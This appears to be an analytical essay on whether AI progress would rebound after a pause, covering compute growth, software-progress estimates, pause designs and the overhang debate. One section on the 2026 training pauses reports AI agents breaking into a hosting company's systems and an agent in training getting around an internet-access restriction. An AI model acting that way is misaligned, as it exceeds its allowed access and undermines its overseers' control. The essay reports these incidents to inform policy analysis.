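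The Vogtle plant in Georgia supports the first part of that prediction. Its two new reactors were the first that American companies had both started and finished since the 1970s wave of construction. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion. The reactor design was also new, so inexperience with building reactors was only one of the problems. Because the plant still had to meet existing safety rules, it is evidence of how hard it is to restart construction, but not of what happens when a restriction ends.

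South Korea kept building reactors without such a gap, and Lovering and colleagues found that its costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. This fits the idea that continued construction preserves skills, although South Korea also used standard designs and had different rules and wages.

### Economies after 1945

Whole economies provide the best-known examples of fast recovery. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued in *The End of the Economic Miracle* that a country's long-run output depends on the skills of its workforce, which improve slowly and steadily. War destroys factories and disrupts trade, but most of the skills survive and keep improving. Once the war ends, output can grow quickly until it reaches the level those skills allow, which is higher than the prewar level. Growth then slows to its normal rate.

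A standard economic model shows why growth can be so fast in the first years of recovery. Suppose output depends one-third on capital and two-thirds on labour, and a war destroys half the capital but leaves the workforce intact. Output falls by only about 21%, while the return on an additional machine rises by about 59%, so each rebuilt factory adds much more to output than it would have before the war.

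Tamás Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, tested Jánossy's idea by comparing industrial countries. Countries that the war had pushed further below their earlier growth path tended to grow faster, even well after they had regained their prewar output. Barry Eichengreen and Albrecht Ritschl (2009), in *Understanding West German economic growth in the 1950s*, found that the wartime shock and its consequences explained more of West Germany's rapid growth than either the usual tendency of poorer countries to catch up with richer ones or the movement of workers out of farming. They found little support for the theory that defeat had helped growth by removing old institutions.

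These results support catch-up growth, but people rebuilding an economy mostly know what to build. German engineers in 1948 already knew how to make steel and lay railway track, and they could often install newer equipment than they had lost. Researchers at the frontier of a technology don't yet know how to make what comes next. If a pause stops them from making the next discovery, money and trained workers can speed up the search when it resumes, but someone still has to make the discovery.

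Western Europe and Japan could also import methods that the United States had developed while their economies were in ruins. A country that paused a technology alone might similarly catch up quickly by copying what others had learned, but after a worldwide pause there would be nobody ahead to copy.

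## How much AI progress would continue during a pause

How much AI progress would continue during a pause depends on how much of it normally comes from computing power rather than software, meaning better methods and data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into a single scale of capability. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, close to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper estimated that better software alone would still add about 0.3 units a year if the computing power for each training run stayed fixed. By this estimate, slightly more than half of AI progress could continue without larger training runs. But software's contribution could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or from about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

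### The supply of chips and who uses it

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled that year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips, more than OpenAI's whole supply at the end of 2025.

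Most of this growth in computing power comes from larger budgets. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, while the big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. The improvement per dollar comes from engineering and might continue fairly well during a pause. Spending depends on how much money buyers expect to make from AI.

A ban on training would leave much of the present demand for AI chips in place. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest run smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

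Even the leading developers use many of their chips to serve customers, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that research and training took most of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. If the five leading developers all devoted 60% of their chips to research and training, banning that work at those companies would free less than 30% of the world's supply. A ban that also covered smaller developers would free somewhat more.

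These shares describe how companies use chips now, but companies buy new chips partly because they expect better models. A long ban would give them less reason to buy, even if customers kept using the existing models. The date of the ban also matters, because the leading developers are taking a growing share of the supply. In an Epoch AI illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the world's computing power. If they quadruple theirs each year while the world's supply triples, they have about 80% within five years. A ban starting then would hurt chipmakers much more than one starting in 2026.

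### From slack to shortage

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), by Steve Newman, argues that AI grew so quickly after 2022 because it could use resources that already existed for other purposes. Chipmakers were producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch their factories to AI. The world's supply of AI computing power has since grown a thousandfold.

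Newman calls this an overhang, which broadens the word again to cover slack anywhere in the economy. He thinks the slack is running out. Rents for the ageing H100 chip had been falling, but they began to rise steeply in 2026 because customers wanted every available chip, old or new. Epoch AI estimates that hourly chip rents rose about 30% that year. One analyst Newman cites expects that in 2027 AI will take 69% of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

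During a chip shortage, a training ban might barely reduce chip orders, because companies with customers waiting could use the idle chips to run existing models. This demand would also slow the restart after the ban, since developers would have to outbid those companies for chips, or cut back their own services, before they could train much larger models.

A training ban would also give chip designers more reason to specialise in running models, since the remaining buyers would need chips for that. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, already grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If designers did specialise further, some of the new chips might be less suitable for training, much as airline engines became less suitable for supersonic aircraft.

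The growth of computing power may slow even without a pause. Newman reports a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030, after which AI computing power could not keep growing at the current rate. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. If recent growth continued, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built around 2030, but these delays push the date to about 2035. As with battleships in the 1920s, extending the old trend may therefore overstate how much progress would be lost to a pause.

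### Estimates of software progress

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of a given capability. Ho and others (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed fell by a factor of three each year. Estimates based on newer data are higher.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing power needed | Range |
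|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The third figure is a best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews the evidence and calls it "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used, and they may tune models to do well on the tests. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical margins of error and others are personal judgements.

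The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It found reductions of 16-fold to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025, and predicted a 20-fold reduction for the following year. "Catch-up" here means reaching a level that an earlier model has reached, not catch-up growth after a pause.

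Matching an existing level of AI capability with less computing power is often easier than reaching a new level, because a small model can learn from a larger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance and needed only 3% of the computing power to train. This method, called distillation, reduces the computing power needed for existing capabilities but does not by itself produce a model better than the best one available. Under a worldwide cap on training runs, developers could keep distilling the largest existing models into smaller ones, but nobody could train a much larger model to distill from. MIRI's estimate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve under a cap.

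### Methods that work best in large training runs

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in small and large training runs, but they did not have enough data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that the largest gains depend on scale.

Researchers trained small language models with and without improvements introduced by 2023. At the smallest scale, all the improvements together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for methods they had not tested raised the total to about 76 times. The 2024 study, which mostly reflected larger models, had found a 22,000-fold improvement over roughly the same period.

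Much of the difference may come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extended this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated that switching to an early form of the Transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352.

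The other important change was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. Researchers based the 2020 rule partly on experiments that were too small. Its errors hardly mattered at the sizes tested but grew with scale, and by 2023 a corrected rule reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. Together, the new design and the corrected rule account for 88% of the total improvement that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

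If this is right, software progress would slow under a cap on training runs even if researchers worked as hard as before, because part of the yearly gain has come from using known methods in ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers add computing power, with no new invention, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A cap would stop the advantage over LSTMs from growing.

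Gains from scale would return once developers could train larger models again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods raise capabilities only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, methods that researchers developed under a cap could take effect together in the first large training runs after it ended, much as the parts of the new optical fibre systems did.

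But researchers might not discover such methods without large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. Many improvements also work well at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. The first large runs after a cap might therefore bring failures as well as sudden gains, and developers might need several runs to learn which methods work.

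The evidence for scale dependence is still thin. The largest Transformers tested had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. Epoch AI objects that applying the results to large models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. It also points out that AI capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Better data may explain this more easily than scale does, and researchers could keep improving data under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with data or with newer methods for training models to reason.

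### The training pauses of 2026

Two leading developers stopped some of their own training in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

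Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused training for several weeks in the environments it considered riskier.

In September, OpenAI announced a broader stop after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the stop covered all other training and testing of the company's most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. OpenAI set no end date. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

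The summer pauses were far too short to test for catch-up growth. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, it grows only about 5% in two weeks. The missed progress is about 0.02 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues. In simulations, their method needed two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress, so a developer could make up two lost weeks long before anyone noticed the faster growth. The method also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

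A model released soon after a pause could also be mistaken for a jump in progress. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after its largest run could resume, and the model took first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. But OpenAI had already been discussing the model's abilities in early August, so the release did not reflect a burst of progress after the pause.

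These stops also left most inputs and much of the experience intact, because the companies kept their staff and chips and other research continued. The pauses had a technical cause as well as a safety policy, since the companies were waiting partly for their own engineers to improve security. A long halt imposed by governments would differ in all these respects.

### Export controls on China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies can still develop AI with whatever chips they can get, so the controls are closer to a partial restriction on chips than to a ban on training.

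China is severely short of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Yet Newman thinks the best Chinese models are only about eight months behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI found that a model by the Chinese company Z.ai matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

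Chinese developers have ways to keep up besides better software, so their progress doesn't show that software can largely make up for missing chips. They use American models to generate training data and learn which approaches succeed from American work. Some also obtain restricted chips. Trade records for 2024 and 2025 show China importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

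The controls have not ended, so they cannot show how fast a developer grows once chips become available. If they ended, Chinese companies might advance quickly by buying or renting chips that manufacturers already know how to make. That would test how developers use a sudden increase in computing power, although the Chinese companies would still have American models to copy.

### Three ways to design a pause

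The figures above allow a rough comparison of a cap on the largest training runs, a halt to all research on AI capabilities, and a halt that also stops the production of AI chips. Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute like this:

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here *b* is software quality, and *k* measures how much capability rises with training compute. Their average value for *k* is 0.168. The table applies this value to a five-year pause and gives the results in years of normal progress, at 0.55 units a year. These are illustrative calculations, not forecasts.

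| Design | Computing power | Software | Progress during the pause | Jump available at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest runs | Grows 2.5-fold a year | Improves at its old rate | 2.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Halt to capability research | Grows ninefold in total | Stops | None | 0.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Halt that includes chips | Stops | Stops | None | None | 5 years |

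The calculation for the halt to capability research assumes that yearly spending on chips stays at its 2025 level, that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, and that no chips wear out. The estimates in all three rows assume that the largest training run uses the same share of the world's chips after the pause as before it, and that nobody forgets anything. Forgetting would matter most in the two full halts, where it could cancel a jump of 0.7 years.

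The cap allows the largest jump but causes the smallest lasting delay, because software keeps improving throughout. The jump is still smaller than the five years of progress that would come from a full return to trend after a complete stop. One reason is that the world's chip supply has been growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Developers were able to expand those runs about fourfold a year partly by using a larger share of all chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. The jump after a cap ranges from 1.0 to 1.7 years across the values of *k* that Ho and colleagues found for different families of models.

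Methods that work better at larger scale would make the jump larger. If half of the yearly software gain comes from using known methods in larger runs, progress during the cap falls from 2.7 years to 1.4, the jump at the end rises from 1.4 years to 2.2, and the lasting delay rises to 1.4 years. If researchers can discover the best new methods only through large runs, some of those gains would come later, through ordinary research.

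A cap also becomes harder to enforce as software improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses estimates of a threefold yearly gain from software and a 1.3-fold yearly gain from cheaper chips. At those rates, a model that costs $100 million to train at the start of a five-year cap would cost about $110,000 at the end. To stop more people from reaching that capability, regulators would have to lower the cap or monitor smaller amounts of computing power each year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that methods improve more slowly at small scale, the cost would fall by less.

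Developers could use the gap fastest after a cap, because many of the chips would already be installed. Epoch AI estimates that renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a new data centre takes one to two years. Developers might still need new sites for the very largest runs, because large models are easier to train when the chips are concentrated, and companies that only run models can spread their chips over many smaller sites. The record computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

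After a halt that included chips, developers could at first get more computing power for training only by using chips that had been serving customers. Further growth would require making new chips, and Epoch AI estimates that an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. But factories that made chips for phones and games throughout the halt could switch to AI chips much sooner, as they did after 2022. A ban on AI chips alone could therefore rebuild some of the slack that Newman describes, and computing power might grow very quickly for several years after the ban ended.

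## The dispute over catch-up after an AI pause

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing among people who all considered AI dangerous. None of them defended the six-month pause. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and gave two reasons such a pause could leave the world worse off. Developers who ignored it would gain on those who followed it, and once it ended, AI would quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

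### The case against pausing

Alexander expected a pause to slow research on methods only slightly and hardware progress "not at all". When the pause ended, every company would hurry to use the better hardware, and progress that would have been spread over six months would arrive in "one giant jump". He thought gradual progress was safer because developers can find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones.

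After a pause of only six months, though, the jump would be small. If the supply of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability relates to computing power implies that the extra chips would be worth less than two months of normal progress.

Matthew Barnett, another participant, was more worried about long pauses. He thought capabilities could jump almost overnight once developers could use all their chips for training, and that a longer pause would produce a bigger jump. Because governments could foresee this, they might keep extending the pause or lift it very slowly. He gave a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Lifting a pause very slowly would prevent the overnight jump, so a single pause is unlikely to cause both of the problems he feared.

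Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe by confining safety researchers to weak models, driving development underground or abroad, and making a sudden jump more likely. She expected the computing power a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, a 16-fold increase over ten years. She doubted that ending the pause gradually would fully remove the risk of a jump, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

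Belrose is right that any catch-up, even a gradual one, means faster growth than normal for a time. But by the same relation, 16 times as much computing power amounts to only about ten months of normal progress, a small gain after a ten-year wait. Growth in the number of chips could more than triple that.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists catch-up among 14 ways a pause could do harm. If hardware and methods kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards, without giving society a chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and governments could no longer control them. Bostrom does not estimate how likely or how large the surge would be.

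### Replies to the overhang argument

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (RobertM, 2024) argues that critics of pausing often confuse the claim that catch-up makes a pause less useful than it first appears with the claim that catch-up makes a pause worse than no pause at all. The second claim holds only if most progress in alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) comes from studying models close to superhuman ability. The rebound must also be so fast that researchers know less about alignment at each level of capability than they would have without the pause.

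RobertM thinks critics need to show that the rebound after a pause would be larger than the delay, because the delay is the direct effect and the rebound is a side effect. This argument concerns the burden of proof and is not evidence about the rebound itself. On the rebound, RobertM points out that AI progress depends on hardware, methods, and supporting infrastructure such as tools for large training runs and teams of skilled people. A pause would reduce demand for all of these. Many of the steps missed during the pause would also depend on earlier ones, so developers could not complete them all at once when it ended.

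Readers objected that chipmakers have other customers and that demand for existing models would keep growing. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco expects falling costs and wider adoption to keep raising demand for computing power even if the best models improve more slowly. But it also counts better models as one of the two main sources of growth in that demand. Demand would probably keep rising but end up lower than it would have been without a pause, which would weaken the catch-up without preventing it.

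The argument about steps that must happen in order may be weaker now that AI does some of the research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. If so, developers with plenty of chips might get through the missing steps quickly by running more AI researchers. However, the estimate relies on private data, and the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain takes more computing power.

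Some people go further and argue that developers should advance AI as fast as possible so that unused hardware never builds up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book on the dangers of AI. They argue that if building an AI takes more computing power than running it, an overhang will appear even without a pause, because the same chips can run many copies once training ends.

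Yudkowsky and Soares add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This may be evidence about his motives, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The growth in hardware is more relevant. The thousandfold rise in AI computing power that Second Thoughts describes happened without any pause, so rapid AI progress has both used up spare chips and given companies a reason to make many more.

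### The 32,000-fold calculation

One reader of RobertM's post estimated how much larger a training run could be after a three-year cap. The reader expected three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power. Better methods would add at least another factor of 64. The reader said spending on the largest training run had been tripling every year and would at least double each year during the pause, for a factor of eight.

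*64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768*

The table compares these factors with the growth rates that Epoch AI and others have estimated since.

| Source of growth over three years | Reader's factor | Factor at estimated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 64 | 2.2 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 7 |
| Better methods | 64 | 27 to 1,000 |

The hardware factor is far too high. The reader took a fourfold gain in running AI models from one graphics card to the next and assumed a similar gain every year. But Nvidia released those two cards in 2020 and 2022, and the next one in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year, the factor would be 2.2.

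The spending factor is plausible if companies keep buying chips. If total AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would grow 16-fold in three years. Cheaper computing would account for a factor of 2.2, and larger budgets for the remaining factor of about seven. RobertM objected that the reader was assuming companies would keep planning larger training runs for as long as a pause prevented them, and asked what would happen if the pause lasted ten years.

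A factor of 64 for better methods is cautious by recent estimates, but most of it should not be counted in the jump. Under a cap, developers can use most better methods immediately in the models they are still allowed to train.

That leaves roughly a 16-fold increase from chips alone, which is worth about ten months of normal progress.

Without a pause, growth over the same three years would exceed the 32,000-fold figure. At the reader's rates, hardware and methods would still improve 64-fold each, and spending would triple every year, for 27-fold growth. The total would be about 110,000-fold, so the largest training run after the pause would be less than a third as powerful as it would have been without one.

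Newer estimates also suggest that 32,000-fold growth over three years is ordinary. Epoch AI thinks developers may still be able to increase training compute fivefold a year. If methods also improve sixfold a year, three years of progress without a pause would produce 27,000-fold growth. The reader's figure therefore mostly reflects how fast AI was already advancing, rather than the effect of a pause.

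On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a 32,000-fold increase equals a little over three years of normal progress, and it would not make the new models 32,000 times as capable.

Another reader thought the disagreement depended mainly on the type of pause. This reader wrote that RobertM's argument would be right for a halt to all AI research, but that a cap on the largest models, the only realistic kind of pause, would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. By the estimates used here, developers would indeed recover more than 80% of three years' progress after a three-year cap. But about two-thirds of that would arrive gradually during the cap, so it would not contribute to a sudden jump.

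### Later arrival and a faster final stretch

A pause could delay dangerous AI and still speed up progress in the final period before it arrives.

RobertM describes the critics' worst case with a scale on which AI normally gains one point of capability per time step. Suppose each step is a year. A pause holds AI at zero for nine years, then AI gains ten points in the tenth year and returns to its old trend. The table shows what happens if AI becomes dangerous at different levels of capability.

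| Dangerous level | Reached without a pause | Reached with a pause | Time from zero to danger without a pause | Time from zero to danger after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Year 2 | Year 9.2 | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 5 points | Year 5 | Year 9.5 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 10 points | Year 10 | Year 10 | 10 years | 1 year |

If AI becomes dangerous at five points, the pause delays the danger by four and a half years, even though AI later catches up fully. But once AI starts improving again, people have only six months to study it and adapt before it becomes dangerous. If the dangerous level is ten points, the pause does not delay the danger, and people still lose most of their time with intermediate systems. If the level is well above ten, AI covers the final stretch at normal speed, after the catch-up is over.

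A three-year cap would have milder effects. By the estimates above, it would leave AI about six months behind its old trend. If developers closed the ten-month gap within a year of the cap's end, progress that year would be about 1.8 times as fast as normal, and six months of normal progress would take a little over three months. During the cap, however, progress would be only about half as fast as normal. If AI became dangerous soon after the cap ended, researchers would have had more time than usual with the systems that came just before, but less time than usual to prepare once the cap ended.

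RobertM adds that the rebound does harm only if it is faster than the final stretch would have been without a pause. Many people who worry about overhang expect that stretch to last a few years at most. If they are right, safety researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year.

### How much the extra time is worth

People who agree on the size of the jump can still disagree about pausing, because they differ on how valuable time with weak models is compared with time with strong ones. Belrose thinks that safety research progresses mainly through experiments on capable systems, and that the theoretical work done before such systems existed achieved little and may have misled the field. She would therefore see little benefit in extra years with weak models and a major drawback in losing even a few months with strong ones.

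Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers are far from knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building stronger AI sooner won't help them learn. They also doubt that steady growth in computing power would keep AI's effects gradual. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual in human terms, but much too fast for other animals to adapt. If AI passes a similar threshold, steady progress up to that point offers little protection, and delay is more valuable.

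Bostrom weighs the benefits of delay against the harm it does to people alive now. In his basic model, advanced AI could greatly extend lives but might kill everyone. Safety research lowers that risk each year, while people continue to die of other causes. His formula leaves out catch-up growth, but one can calculate how much extra risk would cancel the benefit of waiting.

Whether catch-up growth makes a delay a mistake depends heavily on how much safety research achieves in the meantime. Suppose launching the AI immediately carries a 20% risk. If safety research halves the risk every year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 2.6 years, which lowers the risk to about 3.4%. The delay would still be worthwhile unless catch-up growth pushed the risk back up to about 15%. If safety research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is eight months, which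 lowers the risk only to 18.6%. An increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point from catch-up growth would then be enough to make the delay a mistake.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of human-level general intelligence, because they can then test the system and use it in their research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. That pause would leave less time for an overhang to build up than a long pause starting now. But new chips could still let developers run many more copies of the finished system when the pause ended.

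How long a pause lasts also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom notes that if the leading developer stops alone, the pause ends naturally when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. A strictly enforced worldwide ban can last longer still and is more likely to become permanent. His models leave out the interests of future generations, and someone who gives those interests great weight could accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction.

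### The debate over pacing in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Supporters mostly spoke of "pacing" AI rather than pausing it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and later resume "in a worse position". He describes pacing as choosing the speed of progress and slowing down when institutions cannot keep up.

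The word "overhang" gained another meaning in this debate. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, uses it for gaps that advancing models create, and argues that a slower pace would help the leading companies by giving them time to reduce those gaps. Slowing down would thus reduce overhangs in this sense, whereas critics of a pause think it would cause the kind they warn about.

Pacing can create an overhang in the older sense too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that a company uses to make its AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to this work before the cap. If the cap ended suddenly, the company could return to 64% and have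 more than four times as much computing power for capability research, using chips it already owned. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would probably be too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

Companies could also build up other reserves during a full pause. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They could not train better models, but they might generate training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The forecasting group sees this pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that let training resume.

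AI Futures Project also argues that most of the delay from a fixed limit on research computing would come while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather slow progress later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. One of its proposals would let companies use an AI in their own research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. The group expects this rule to slow progress more as AI becomes more capable.

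If only the United States slows down, how long it can do so without losing its lead depends partly on how much its rivals rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have less new work to copy. The United States could then slow down for longer than the six-to-seven-month gap suggests, which would give an overhang more time to build up.
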